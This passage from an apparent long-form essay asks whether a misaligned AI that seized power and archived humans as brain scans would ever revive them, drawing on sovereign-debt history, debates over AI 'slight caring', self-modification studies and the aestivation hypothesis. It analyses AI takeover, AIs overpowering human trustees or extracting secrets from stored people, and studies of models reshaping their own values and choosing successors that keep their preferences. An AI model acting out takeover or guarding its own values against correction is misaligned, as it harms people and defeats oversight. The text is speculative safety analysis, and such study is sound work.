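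Real economies are less regular, so the general proof requires investments that pay out in whatever circumstances the country would have borrowed, and a limit on how far its debt can grow. The country then defaults when its debt peaks, because the money it saves by not repaying is enough to cover everything it would later have borrowed.

Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (2000) challenged the assumption that a country can default and then safely invest its savings abroad. If nobody can make binding promises, whoever takes those savings might keep them. The country may therefore still need its old lenders, and the prospect of losing them can be enough to make it repay.

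This is a good reply for countries, but it doesn't help archived people much. A secure AI could store its own energy and materials, so it wouldn't have to trust anyone with its savings.

Medieval rulers sometimes turned on their creditors once they could get money elsewhere. North and Weingast mention Edward I of England, who confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century after Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a rich military order, in similar circumstances. An AI that relied on human engineers would be in the same position once it had built enough robots to replace them.

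North and Weingast also note that rulers often defaulted during wars, when they might not survive long enough to need more credit. A secure AI wouldn't have that reason to default, and it could plan very far ahead. But these differences make it more reliable only towards those who still have something to offer it.

### What archived people would lack

Lenders to the Crown benefited from repeated dealings with it, a share of political power, and control over money it wanted. Archived people probably could not have any of these themselves.

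A person in storage has nothing more to give the AI, so she can't rely on its wanting to deal with her again. She might benefit if the AI wanted to persuade other people to enter storage, because they could ask what had happened to her. The bankers of 1672 may have received something in 1706 for a similar reason, since the government still needed other lenders to trust it. But the AI would lose this incentive once everyone was in storage, because it would have nobody left to persuade.

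Archived people can't vote, but somebody else might hold a veto on their behalf. North and Weingast stress that Parliament's motives were no nobler than the king's. The system worked because several parties had to agree to any change, and some of those parties represented lenders. An AI could imitate this by dividing itself into parts that can block one another, but if the parts all have the same goals, they will all agree to break the promise.

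Even a sympathetic veto-holder might be unable to bring about revival. Cox points out that when the tax behind a loan raised too little, lenders could be paid in full only under a new law, so either the Crown or Parliament could cause a partial default by refusing to agree to one. Similarly, a veto could protect an archive from deletion, but revival requires somebody to act, and another veto-holder could block that action.

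Control over an asset helps secure repayment only if the debtor can't take the asset. Before going into storage, people could leave money with a trustee to pay for their revival, as some cryonics patients do, but a secure AI could overpower the trustee. The AI might also be able to extract a secret. If a woman in the archive were the only person who knew how to unlock a machine the AI wanted, the AI could try to read the answer from her brain, or question copies of her until one gave it away.

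### Several AIs of similar strength

A trustee as powerful as the AI would be much harder to overpower. Suppose four AIs take control together and none can defeat the others. None is fully secure, so each has to consider how the rest will respond to its actions. They could agree to revive everyone by a certain date, inspect one another's archives, and stop trading with any AI that broke the agreement.

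Suppose each AI gains 10 units of resources a year from trading with each of the others, and reviving the people in its archive would use 1 unit. If one trading partner threatens to stop trading for a year unless an AI revives its archived people, the AI would lose 10 units by refusing and only 1 by complying, so the threat is more than strong enough. But the partner would also lose 10 units by carrying it out, so it needs a reason to make the threat, and the AI needs a reason to believe it. The partner might gain from the revival itself, or the other AIs might punish it for ignoring a breach.

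So four AIs could probably enforce revival without much trouble if they wanted to. English lenders wanted their own money back, but the AIs would need a different motive.

One of the AIs might want people alive, but then it would be simpler to ask the others for copies of their records and revive everyone itself. Enforcement would matter only if another AI refused to hand over its records or objected to the revival.

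The AIs might also favour a rule that winners must revive whomever they store, because any of the four could lose a future war and end up in storage. If an AI thinks it has a 10% chance of losing and values its own revival at 1,000, the rule is worth 100 to it. But the AIs would write the rule and could limit it to AIs, since including people would take extra resources without making any of the four safer. They might still include people if they couldn't agree on which minds to leave out, or if they feared that a winner would exploit any exception, but these possibilities are too weak to rely on when eight billion lives are at stake.

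AIs might also revive people to show one another that they keep promises even to those who can't retaliate, since doing so would take few resources. The Stop of the Exchequer gives some reason to doubt that this would persuade other AIs. Lenders could see that the Crown treated its debts to the bankers differently from debts backed by Parliament, and AIs could likewise distinguish promises to people from promises to each other. If they could read one another's code, they would also have better evidence than revivals of whether the others keep promises.

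An agreement would also last only as long as the balance of power behind it. North and Weingast say that the balance between Crown and Parliament held for well over sixty years, before the Crown's power declined. If one AI started to grow faster than the rest, Fearon's problem would return, because that AI couldn't credibly promise to respect the agreement once it was far ahead. The four AIs could also merge into one, with nobody outside to check it.

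The AIs would therefore have to revive people early, while the AIs were still rivals. That is also when each would worry most that the revived people might help one of the others. They would be most worried about people with bodies and access to machines. They would worry much less about uploads running on a sealed computer that all four AIs could inspect, so uploads might be the easiest form of revival to agree on.

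## An AI that cares a little about people

An AI might also revive people because it wants them to have good lives. This motive can persist once the AI is secure, because it doesn't depend on rivals, buyers or simulators. In the earlier formula, the motive adds to B, the benefit of having people live again, and security removes most of R, the burden of reviving them. An AI with *slight caring*, enough concern for people to spend a tiny share of its resources on them, could therefore leave its archive alone during the takeover and revive everyone afterwards.

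### Christiano's argument from human kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online exchange with Soares that a misaligned AI might well care this much. He defined "kindness" as caring about what existing weak creatures want. Humans kill cows when they benefit from it, but Christiano thinks they would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker creatures want. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth must therefore expect it to be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species we have observed.

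Companies train language models to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and reward the models for at least appearing kind. Christiano also thinks that messy goals make some kindness more likely. To illustrate with made-up numbers, an AI with 100 unrelated drives, each with a 1% chance of including some concern for people, would have a 63% chance of caring about people at least a little. Training would put hardly any pressure on the AI to lose such a small concern.

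Yudkowsky's objection, as Christiano summarises it, is that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict other people, and religion. On this view, aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind, and AIs almost none. Christiano thinks the list supports his side, because if ten accidents each made humans kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and other minds will have had accidents too. He accepts that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if its training kept putting it in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

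One species is very little evidence, and humans have a mixed record with weaker creatures. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that people spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on protecting animals, so a weak motive to be kind achieves little when a stronger one works against it. This matters less for people in an archive. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an advanced AI would have no practical use for humans, and so no reason to mistreat them as a by-product of something else. Research on stored people would be an exception, but it would probably end eventually.

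### How much caring it would take

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates what an AI would give up by keeping people alive. The main loss comes from delay, because galaxies keep drifting out of reach while the AI builds shelters and moves people into them. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and very probably less than a year, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would mean giving up more, though probably still less than a billionth. If the AI kept people only as uploads, he suggests it would lose about a trillionth, again mostly from the delay while it rounds people up and scans them.

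An AI with an archive of scans has already accepted that delay, so it only has to run the people it has stored. Greenblatt thinks that even giving humanity an entire star in the long term would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of a patient AI's resources, which is less than a hundred-millionth of his estimate for uploads. The AI could therefore care about the stored people much less than his better-known figures imply and still have enough reason to revive them.

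He guessed that there was about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting both their own concern and payment by others, such as aliens. He allowed a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, might be racing one another, or might never get round to it. Since 0.85 × 0.8 is 0.68, he put the chance of a small motive that was also sufficient at around 70%. He gave perhaps a 30% chance to a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources.

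In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated separately the chances that AIs would keep humans alive out of their own concern and because of trade. He put the chance that AIs intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on this at about 35%, compared with 75% for trade. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to his original 85%. He agrees that they are not independent, since learning that kindness is rare would lower both. But much of his optimism still came from trade, because the chance from the AI's own concern alone was only about 35%.

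These are guesses, and Greenblatt wrote "idk" next to the 35%. Elsewhere in the discussion he gave roughly 50%. A commenter who argued with him at length thought at most about 25% was reasonable and would personally go much lower.

The 35% is also about people who are still alive. It may be too low for archived people, because reviving them would take much less than a ten-billionth of the AI's resources. It may also be too high, because an AI unwilling to kill anyone might still see no need to revive anyone.

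### Why paused uploads might be run

Greenblatt expected that an AI with almost any motive to run paused uploads would run them, because doing so takes so few resources. In the formula, even a tiny B is larger than R when R is nearly zero.

Another commenter, arguing against keeping people alive in bodies, gave figures that show how small R could be. He estimated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second. A person in a body might need 100 times their own weight in supporting material, so keeping them alive for one second would tie up matter that could otherwise perform about 10³⁹ operations. All the computers in the world today would need about three billion years to perform that many.

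The same figure implies that uploads would need very little matter. If an upload needs 10²⁵ operations a second, which is a generous allowance, one kilogram of this ideal computer could run 10 billion people, more than are alive today. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but a computer a billion times less efficient could still run all 10 billion people if it weighed a million tons.

This is a good argument for expecting an AI to run uploads if it wants these particular people to be alive. But Greenblatt was talking about "some uploads", and an AI with a faint interest in humans might run a few hundred of them and leave the rest in storage. It might also want something slightly different from reviving anybody, and in that case the fact that revival takes few resources wouldn't make it more likely.

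### A share of the budget or a weak preference

*I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, a comment on Greenblatt's post, makes the main objection with an example about fruit. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Someone who enjoys variety might buy several kinds of fruit, but if apples are only their tenth favourite, they may still buy none. The commenter thinks an AI would not act on small motives by default, and would need some extra feature, such as a taste for variety, to do so.

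The disagreement is about two kinds of caring. Let W be the AI's total resources and c the amount needed to revive one person.

- If the AI sets aside a fixed share s for people, it can revive sW/c of them. As it grows richer, it can revive more.
- If the AI values a revived person as much as an amount v of resources spent on its main goal, it revives everyone when v > c and nobody when v < c. Its wealth makes no difference.

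The table compares them using made-up values. Turchin's space station needed about 10 tons of material per person, and the table assumes an upload needs 1 kilogram.

| What the AI controls | Fixed share of a trillionth, 10 tons per person | Each person worth 1 ton, 10 tons per person | Each person worth 1 ton, 1 kilogram per upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mass of the Earth | 600 million revived | Nobody revived | Everyone revived |
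| The mass of all the planets | Everyone revived | Nobody revived | Everyone revived |
| A galaxy | Everyone revived | Nobody revived | Everyone revived |

Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming a taste for variety. By slight caring he meant that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even after learning how much it had. He would call the fruit example a slight preference instead. He thinks humans often care in the first way, and says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour humans, who just happened to be using some of the matter first.

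Several commenters thought caring about shares was a human quirk and a poor fit for an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. One said such a trait would badly damage an AI's general abilities. That seems exaggerated if the AI loses only a trillionth of its resources, but nobody in the discussion had evidence about which kind of caring an AI tends to learn from training.

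The fruit example is a stronger argument against preserving the Earth than against reviving an archive. Preserving the Earth could delay the AI's expansion and make it lose entire galaxies, and a weak preference would rarely outweigh that. Reviving uploads that the AI has already scanned takes so little matter that even a weak preference might be enough, as the last column shows.

The same commenter also argued that revival is less likely if it takes several decisions. Suppose an AI usually picks what it values most but sometimes picks something else, and has a 5% chance of choosing revival in a single decision. If it has to make that choice four times, while it builds the computers, repairs the records, designs a world for people to live in and finally starts them running, the chance falls to 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. This applies only to an AI that can change its mind partway through.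 A more consistent AI would either carry out the whole plan or never start it.

### Better uses for the same concern

Even an AI that reserves resources for people might prefer to use them for something other than reviving the archive. In an example he gave Christiano, Soares said he might pay $5 for all fish to have what they want, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. He doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because they usually also want to improve the creatures they help. An AI could similarly decide that its budget for humans would do more good if spent on different humans.

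Greenblatt's critic in the long exchange described two ways an AI that cares a little about people might still never revive them. The AI might care about so many other things, each at least as much as people, that people never became its top priority. Or it might consider each block of resources in turn and always find a use it preferred. The first problem shouldn't arise for an AI that gives each concern its own share, since it could give a trillionth of its resources to each of a billion concerns and still have 99.9% left. The second would arise for any AI that compares uses one by one, however many resources it had.

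The AI might also satisfy its concern with imitations. The commenter who compared fake humans to plush toys added that we also accept substitutes for many of the things we want. If the AI only wanted humans to exist, it could create new ones who were easier to run and content with whatever it offered them. They might not be fakes, since they could have experiences and good lives, but creating them would not help anyone whose scan was still in storage.

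The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an extreme version in which a very stingy AI might not scan anyone. It could later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, using a society of AIs that pretend to be human to raise the first generation. This would kill everyone now alive, although humanity would still have a future. The discussion also describes a kinder approach, in which the AI digitizes everyone and either uploads or physically rebuilds them "when more convenient". Both plans are compatible with caring about humanity, but only the second needs an archive of individuals. Even an AI with such an archive could follow the first plan.

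Training could also teach an AI to care about people in the wrong way. The commenter with the fruit example imagined an AI that wanted to create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. If it had spent its training answering requests, it might revive people and arrange their lives so that they constantly needed help. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to keep such specific motives once it reflects on them.

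An AI would be more likely to revive the people in its archive if it cared about what they had wanted. If an archived person wanted to see her children again, the AI couldn't satisfy that wish by creating somebody else. But if she had hated the idea of living as an upload, an AI that respected her wishes might leave her in storage or give her a body, which would take more resources than running her as an upload.

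### Caring that storage already satisfies

An AI might want to keep people from being destroyed but not care whether they are awake. It could then do everything it wanted for them by building an archive and protecting it.

One commenter in an earlier discussion thought that AIs trained on human culture would probably learn to respect the boundaries of other minds. Such an AI would leave people alone because they already existed, but it would have no urge to create humans if there were none. This would be very good for living people but much less helpful to archived people, since the AI could respect them by never touching their records. It might even hesitate to revive them because it couldn't ask for their consent, although it could deal with this by reviving one person and asking her.

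In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a commenter argued that billionaires do sometimes spend a little on things that matter to others. His example was Jeff Bezos, who recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The drawback, he said, is that "you don't get to choose what you get", which for humanity might be storage space for brain scans. An AI that cared a little about people might keep the scans without ever reviving anyone, just as Bezos saved the engines without anyone firing them again.

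Whether a concern for people gives the AI a reason to revive them therefore depends on what the AI counts as a loss. If it thinks that people lose something by spending years in storage, each year gives it a reason to wake them, but if it thinks that only deletion would harm them, it has no such reason. Either concern would lead the AI to keep living people alive, as it does in Greenblatt's argument. The two concerns lead to different actions only once people are in storage.

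### Whether the concern would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Christiano that an AI's kindness might disappear as it thought more carefully about what kindness meant. He compared this to a person from an earlier age being shocked that modern people do nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people do nothing for them because they no longer believe sky gods exist, not because they have become harsher. Habryka thinks a much more intelligent mind might come to see "existing", "weak" and "preference" as similarly confused ideas, and that its improved version of kindness might give no special weight to people who happened to be alive in 2022.

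Christiano replied that this was really a prediction about humans, since it implied that they too would let existing people die if they thought about it long enough. He doubted that people would give up 99% of their kindness in this way. Greenblatt also found it implausible. He said he might be willing to stop existing if the resources had a better use, but would want to keep alive anyone who wanted to go on living.

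Their reply is persuasive about the living, but archived people are a harder case. The kindness Christiano describes is toward creatures that already exist. A brain scan holds the memories and wishes of someone who once lived, so an AI could see her as an existing person who can't currently act, or it could see the scan as instructions for making a person. On the second view, she has no special claim over any other mind the AI could make with the same resources.

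Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to keep a specific wish to harm humans, because on reflection they would probably endorse something less specific than caring about the state of the people now alive. His reasoning also counts against a lasting wish to help those people. Soares expects weak preferences about humans to become distorted, and he doubts that existing people would best satisfy whatever preferences remained.

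Reflection could also help archived people. An AI that at first cared only about not destroying people might ask why destroying them was bad. If it concluded that the harm was in taking away years of life, it would have a reason to revive the archived people. Nobody knows which of these conclusions a superintelligence would reach.

### Whether the concern would reach the AI's successors

A secure AI would probably rebuild itself many times, and each new version would have to inherit its concern for people. If that concern had a 99.9% chance of surviving each redesign, it would have a 90% chance of surviving 100 redesigns, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000.

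The AI would also want to protect its main goal from such losses, and the same measures might protect the smaller concern. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs are competent enough to prevent unintended changes in their descendants' values, even a minimal concern for people will last indefinitely. A commenter replied that the balance was very fragile, because humanity would die out if the AIs valued people even slightly less than other uses of the same resources. The original argument also covers only unintended changes. An AI could deliberately drop a concern it no longer saw the point of, or let its strongest motive crowd out the others. One commenter under Greenblatt's post gave about a 50% chance that AIs would end up effectively maximizing whatever their top motivation was.

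Competition could remove an AI's small concern for people before any AI was secure. If many AIs build successors, those that take the most resources will have the most descendants, and small concerns that slow an AI down may disappear over the generations. Greenblatt answered that an AI could care about people and still do whatever was needed to win, as long as it was patient enough to act on that concern later. His opponent largely accepted this for far-sighted AIs, but expected the earliest ones to be short-sighted and inconsistent, like humans. So the concern is most likely to last if AIs become patient within a few generations. A patient AI would also have a good reason to store people during the competition and revive them afterwards.

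### How stable are the values of current models?

Current language models rarely change their apparent values over a series of conversations. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play characters with different values and compared each character's first two conversations with its full history. Drift was low for every model, and only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters drifted even by the strict measure. But the models struggled to keep characters with moderate values moderate, which is a slightly bad sign for an AI's weak concern for people.

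Longer thought doesn't seem to make models kinder. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that reasoning step by step before answering moved models toward conservation and self-enhancement. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of values, which the paper uses, self-enhancement covers power and achievement and is opposed to concern for the welfare of others. The paper's examples include old models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, so this is only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would reflect.

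Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, came closer to the question by letting six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, then drafted new versions and tried them in test conversations until it declared itself finished or reached a limit. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even in one run of 101 rewrites. But the wording changed a great deal, and in 22 runs the prompt lost one of the core groups of values.

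The models' concern for users depended heavily on the task. When Stroganov gave them no goal, an average of 91% of the prompts in each run contained words about being helpful. When he told them to make themselves happier, the final prompt in eight of 18 runs didn't mention a user and dealt only with the model's own state. He measured only what the prompts said, so the models might still have treated users well. But the result suggests that honesty and curiosity could outlast concern for anyone in particular.

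The models were also poor judges of their own changes. In blind comparisons of GPT-5.1's answers before and after a prompt rewrite, the older prompt did better eight times, the newer one did better three times, and the other seven comparisons had no clear winner. GPT-5.1 had adopted all of these rewrites as improvements. More capable AIs may judge their changes better, but an AI has to notice that it is losing a value before it can prevent the loss.

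*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different starting values, such as openness or conservation, and their scores on a programming benchmark differed as a result. When the agents could also rewrite those values, the gaps between their scores were only about a third as large. Self-modification apparently reduced the effect of the starting values, though coding scores are weak evidence about kindness.

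The most direct evidence about successors comes from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026). Hao and Ho trained five models to identify with different things, such as their goal, preferences or model family, and then asked them to make choices about a successor. Models that had learned to identify with their preferences chose a successor with the same preferences in 96% of cases. Untrained models did so in 98%, so models may wish to pass on their preferences without special training.

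But models that identified with one thing became more willing to give up others. Those that had learned to see themselves as their model family were 17 to 35 percentage points less likely to resist changes to anything else, including their preferences. Models that identified with their goal showed a similar pattern. An AI that identified with its main goal might therefore carefully pass that goal on but let a minor concern for people disappear. Hao and Ho tested only choices between options they had written, and none of the models actually built a successor.

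## An AI that means to revive people but keeps waiting

An AI that cares about archived people and intends to revive them could still leave them in storage for a very long time. This could happen without the AI changing its mind, if each time it considers the archive it finds that reviving them next year would be at least as good as reviving them now.

### Why waiting looks harmless

An archived person isn't bored or frightened while she waits. If the AI revives her after ten thousand years, she will feel as if no time has passed. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) apply similar reasoning to whole civilizations in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They argue that if a mind can pause itself, what matters is how long a wait feels, so even a somewhat impatient civilization might skip over ages to reach a large enough reward.

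Waiting also has advantages. Later methods might repair damage that earlier ones would miss. If scanning destroys the tissue, the AI can't repeat a bad scan, so it would have reason to perfect the technique on something else first. Its resources would also be growing, so a computer that takes a noticeable share of them now might take a trivial share a century later.

The AI's other projects have deadlines. Galaxies move out of reach while it delays its expansion, but a well-kept archive will still be there afterwards. An AI that ranked its tasks by urgency would put revival last and keep postponing it as long as urgent tasks kept coming up.

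In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers whether an AI might neglect people in this way. He observes that humans and their organizations almost never handle tiny priorities well when these take few resources but are unlike the rest of their work, partly because arranging anything takes effort. He thinks AIs undergoing a huge industrial expansion might do better. He finds it "plausible but unlikely" that AIs would be very slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and understand that they are, but "never get around to actually doing this".

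Greenblatt was writing about living people, whom the AI has to protect before its industry kills them. An archive removes that deadline, which seems to make neglect more likely, but it also gives the AI far more chances to act. If the AI had a 0.1% chance of starting revival each year, it would have a better than 99.99% chance of starting within 10,000 years. This assumes that the years are independent, which they wouldn't be if the AI used the same argument for waiting each year and so reached the same conclusion.

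### The procrastination paradox

This problem has a logical version, named after Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, a brief technical note from a research workshop in December 2013. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain it using the example of a button.

An agent wants the button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will face exactly the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

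1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found a sound argument that I will press it later.
3. Either way, I will press it eventually, so I don't need to press it now.

The agent does nothing. Every later step is the same, so it never presses the button.

Each step mistakenly relies on a later one to press the button, so no step ever does. A last step would force the agent to press it, but without one, an agent that trusts its later reasoning completely can prove that it will press the button even though it never does. This follows from *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can show that a statement must be true whenever the system can prove it, the system can already prove that statement, whether or not it is true.

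An agent without this trust presses the button at once, because it can't show that leaving the job to its later self is safe. For the same reason, it can't approve even obviously safe changes to its own code. Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In one, each new version of the agent uses a slightly weaker logic than the last. An agent might then hand over to a successor seven times before it could no longer justify putting the job off. In the other, rewards count for less the later they come, so waiting always makes the reward worth less.

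Fallenstein and Soares accept that a real AI wouldn't reason about the world only by formal proof. They think the problem is more general because the argument requires only that the agent trust its successor enough, and they mention a system based on probabilities that had almost the same problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also warns that agents which trust their future selves without good reason will put tasks off forever. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that reason with probabilities keep their properties over time.

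The paradox is still a poor prediction of what a real AI would do, because it requires endless time, an agent that completely trusts its later self, and no loss from delay. If pressing the button takes no effort and there is, by the agent's own estimate, a one-in-a-billion chance that its later self will fail to press it, the agent should press it now. Reviving people does take resources, though, and if the amount needed keeps falling, the small risk of waiting may be worth accepting for a while.

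### Finding the best date

How long the AI should wait depends on how quickly revival gets easier and how safe the archive is. As before, B is the benefit of revival, which here is the same whenever it happens. The burden starts at R and falls at a rate g, and the AI loses the archive at a rate h. A plan to revive people after t years is then worth

exp(−ht) × (B − R × exp(−gt))

Near the best date, waiting another year saves the AI a fraction g of the remaining burden but puts the whole net benefit at risk with probability h. The best date comes when the two are equal:

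t = (1/g) × ln[R(g + h)/(hB)]

If this is zero or negative, the AI should revive people immediately.

The table uses made-up numbers in which the burden of revival starts out equal to its value (R = B) and falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly risk of losing the archive (h) | Best time to revive people | Burden remaining by then | Chance of losing the archive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 years | 9% | 21% |
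| 0.1% | 46 years | 1% | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 69 years | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million | 115 years | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a trillion | 253 years | a hundred-billionth | 1 in 4 billion |
| None | No best date | – | – |

The AI opens a safer archive later, although the people in it are more likely to be revived. The wait grows slowly, by about 23 years each time the risk falls by a factor of ten. So if revival did get easier this quickly, an AI that hadn't revived anyone after a few thousand years would need some other reason for waiting. Slower progress would allow a much longer wait. If the burden fell by only 0.1% a year and the risk were one in a trillion, the best date for revival would be about 21,000 years away.

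If the archive is perfectly safe and revival keeps getting easier, every revival date is worse than the next. The philosopher John Pollock posed this problem in 1983, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), by asking when to drink a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that improves forever. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) has a harsher example, in which an agent owns a reservoir of value that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount of value to maintain. An agent that expects to live forever never uses the reservoir and keeps giving up value to maintain it.

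Each decision to wait looks sensible, but together they leave the agent with nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses many problems like this, in which each choice seems to suit someone's aims but the series of choices serves them badly.

For revival, at least, the AI could stop waiting once the result was good enough. The most it can ever save by waiting is R, and in the example it has saved 99.9% of that after 69 years. It would lose very little by picking almost any date after that.

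The AI would also have a best date for revival if it were at all impatient. Impatience has the same effect in the formula as risk, so an AI with a perfectly safe archive that valued revival 1% less for each year of delay would revive people after 24 years. Storage can also give the AI a best date. If storage took a millionth of R each year and ended with revival, the best date would be 115 years away. But an AI that planned to keep the original records after revival would save no storage by reviving people.

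So a long delay doesn't by itself mean the AI will never revive anyone. The greater danger is that something changes while people are waiting, including the AI itself. Suppose the AI redesigns itself once a year, and its concern for people has a 99.9% chance of surviving each redesign, as in the earlier example. An AI that knew this would count it as a 0.1% yearly risk and revive people after 46 years. An AI that trusted its successors completely might count only the one-in-a-trillion risk to the records and wait 253 years. By then there would be about a 22% chance that it no longer cared about people.

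### Waiting for the universe to cool

The longest wait anyone has seriously proposed comes from the *aestivation hypothesis*, which Sandberg and colleagues developed to explain why we see no aliens. Animals that aestivate sleep through the hot months. Advanced civilizations might similarly have gone quiet to wait for a colder universe, in which they could do far more computing with the same energy.

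Erasing one bit of information uses an amount of energy proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. It will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it is about 10³⁰ times colder. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a given amount of energy could then support up to 10³⁰ times as much computing. By their figures, the mass of the Earth would eventually provide more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

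"That is not dead which can eternal lie" says the AI would avoid the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which waiting longer is always better, because the universe eventually stops cooling. The AI might also have reason to start after about 270 billion years, when quantum effects rather than heat would begin to limit error correction.

An AI that had set aside a fixed amount of energy for people might have a strong reason to wait, since each person could then live up to 10³⁰ times as long. That possible lifespan doubles about every 14 billion years. If the AI cared only about the expected number of years people would live, it should keep waiting as long as the yearly risk of losing them was below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues think very long survival is possible, because a system that slowly adds backup copies can have some chance of lasting indefinitely.

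But the same AI would accept the wait even if the archive had only a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving it, because the reward would be so large. Most people would presumably rather have a guaranteed thousand years of life than take that gamble. An AI that cared about what they wanted would revive them sooner.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no such reward for waiting. They say Sandberg and colleagues assumed that waste heat had to go into the background radiation, when many other things in today's universe could absorb it. Bennett did some of the early work on reversible computing that the hypothesis relies on.

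For example, a civilization could run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, using the engine to erase errors and putting the resulting disorder into the cold object, until both objects reached the same temperature. The number of errors it could correct would depend on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, regardless of the temperature of the sky.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait while any matter within reach remains unclaimed or unused. In their simple model, waiting would be worthwhile after that, though they aren't sure this would hold in a realistic universe. They checked with Sandberg that they had summarized the original argument fairly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) still includes aestivation among possible explanations for the absence of aliens, but notes that critics have challenged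 its physics and argued that it neglects what a civilization gives up by waiting.

If the rebuttal is right, running people now uses up no more of the AI's resources than running them in a trillion years. The AI might still save energy by running them slowly, because computers waste less per operation at lower speeds. At a thousandth of normal speed, 80 years of life would take 80,000 years, and the people living it wouldn't notice. But this saving doesn't require waiting, because the AI could revive them straight away and run them slowly.

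### What would end the waiting

The AI could count each year that people spend in storage as a loss. In the example with R = B and a perfectly safe archive, a yearly loss of 1% of R would lead it to revive people after 23 years, and a loss of 10% would lead it to revive them at once. An AI that didn't already see storage as a loss would have to add that loss to its goals deliberately.

The AI could also choose a trigger for reviving people, such as the end of its expansion or the point at which reviving everyone would take less than a set share of its resources. The trigger has to be something that will happen and that the AI can recognize. Its methods might never be perfect, and if it waits until "the time is right", it will face the same decision every year. People have similar trouble with treats. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers Shu and Marissa Sharif argue that people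 who save a good bottle of wine for the perfect occasion tend to imagine that the occasion is always still ahead.

A fixed date is simpler and would help most with an AI that is short-sighted in the way humans often are. Suppose the AI counts any loss in a future year at half its real size. Reviving people means a loss of 10 units whenever it happens, and each year of delay adds a loss of 3. Reviving them now looks like a loss of 10, while reviving them next year looks like a loss of half of 13, or 6.5. So the AI decides to wait until next year, and then it makes the same decision again.

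If the AI could predict its own behaviour, it would count a four-year delay as a loss of 11 (half of 22), which is worse than acting now, so it would wait three years at most. But if it kept believing that it would act next year, it would do nothing until the yearly loss exceeded 10.

A deadline would work even on an AI that never learned this about itself. If it would lose 100 units by missing the deadline, then in the final year it would compare a loss of 10 from reviving people now with what looks like a loss of 50 later, and it would revive them. But a secure AI sets its own deadlines. It could postpone this one as easily as the revival, unless it had changed its code so that it couldn't, or had sent a copy of the archive out of reach on a probe built to revive everyone on arrival.

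## Archives that already exist: frozen patients and retired AI models

Two kinds of archive already hold people or minds that depend entirely on their keepers. Cryonics organizations freeze people soon after legal death, hoping that future medicine will revive them, and the AI company Anthropic stores models that it no longer offers to the public. These keepers mostly wish them well, so there is more reason to expect revival from them than from a misaligned AI. Even so, the keepers promise much less about revival than about storage.

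### Nine people at Chatsworth

In the 1960s and 1970s, relatives usually paid for a frozen person's storage in instalments. Perry (1992), drawing on records and interviews, counted 17 documented freezings up to 1973. All but one failed, and money was a factor in most of the failures.

The best-known cryonics failures happened in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles. Robert Nelson, who ran the Cryonics Society of California, stored nine people there in three capsules cooled with liquid nitrogen.

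| Capsule | People inside | What went wrong | When they thawed |
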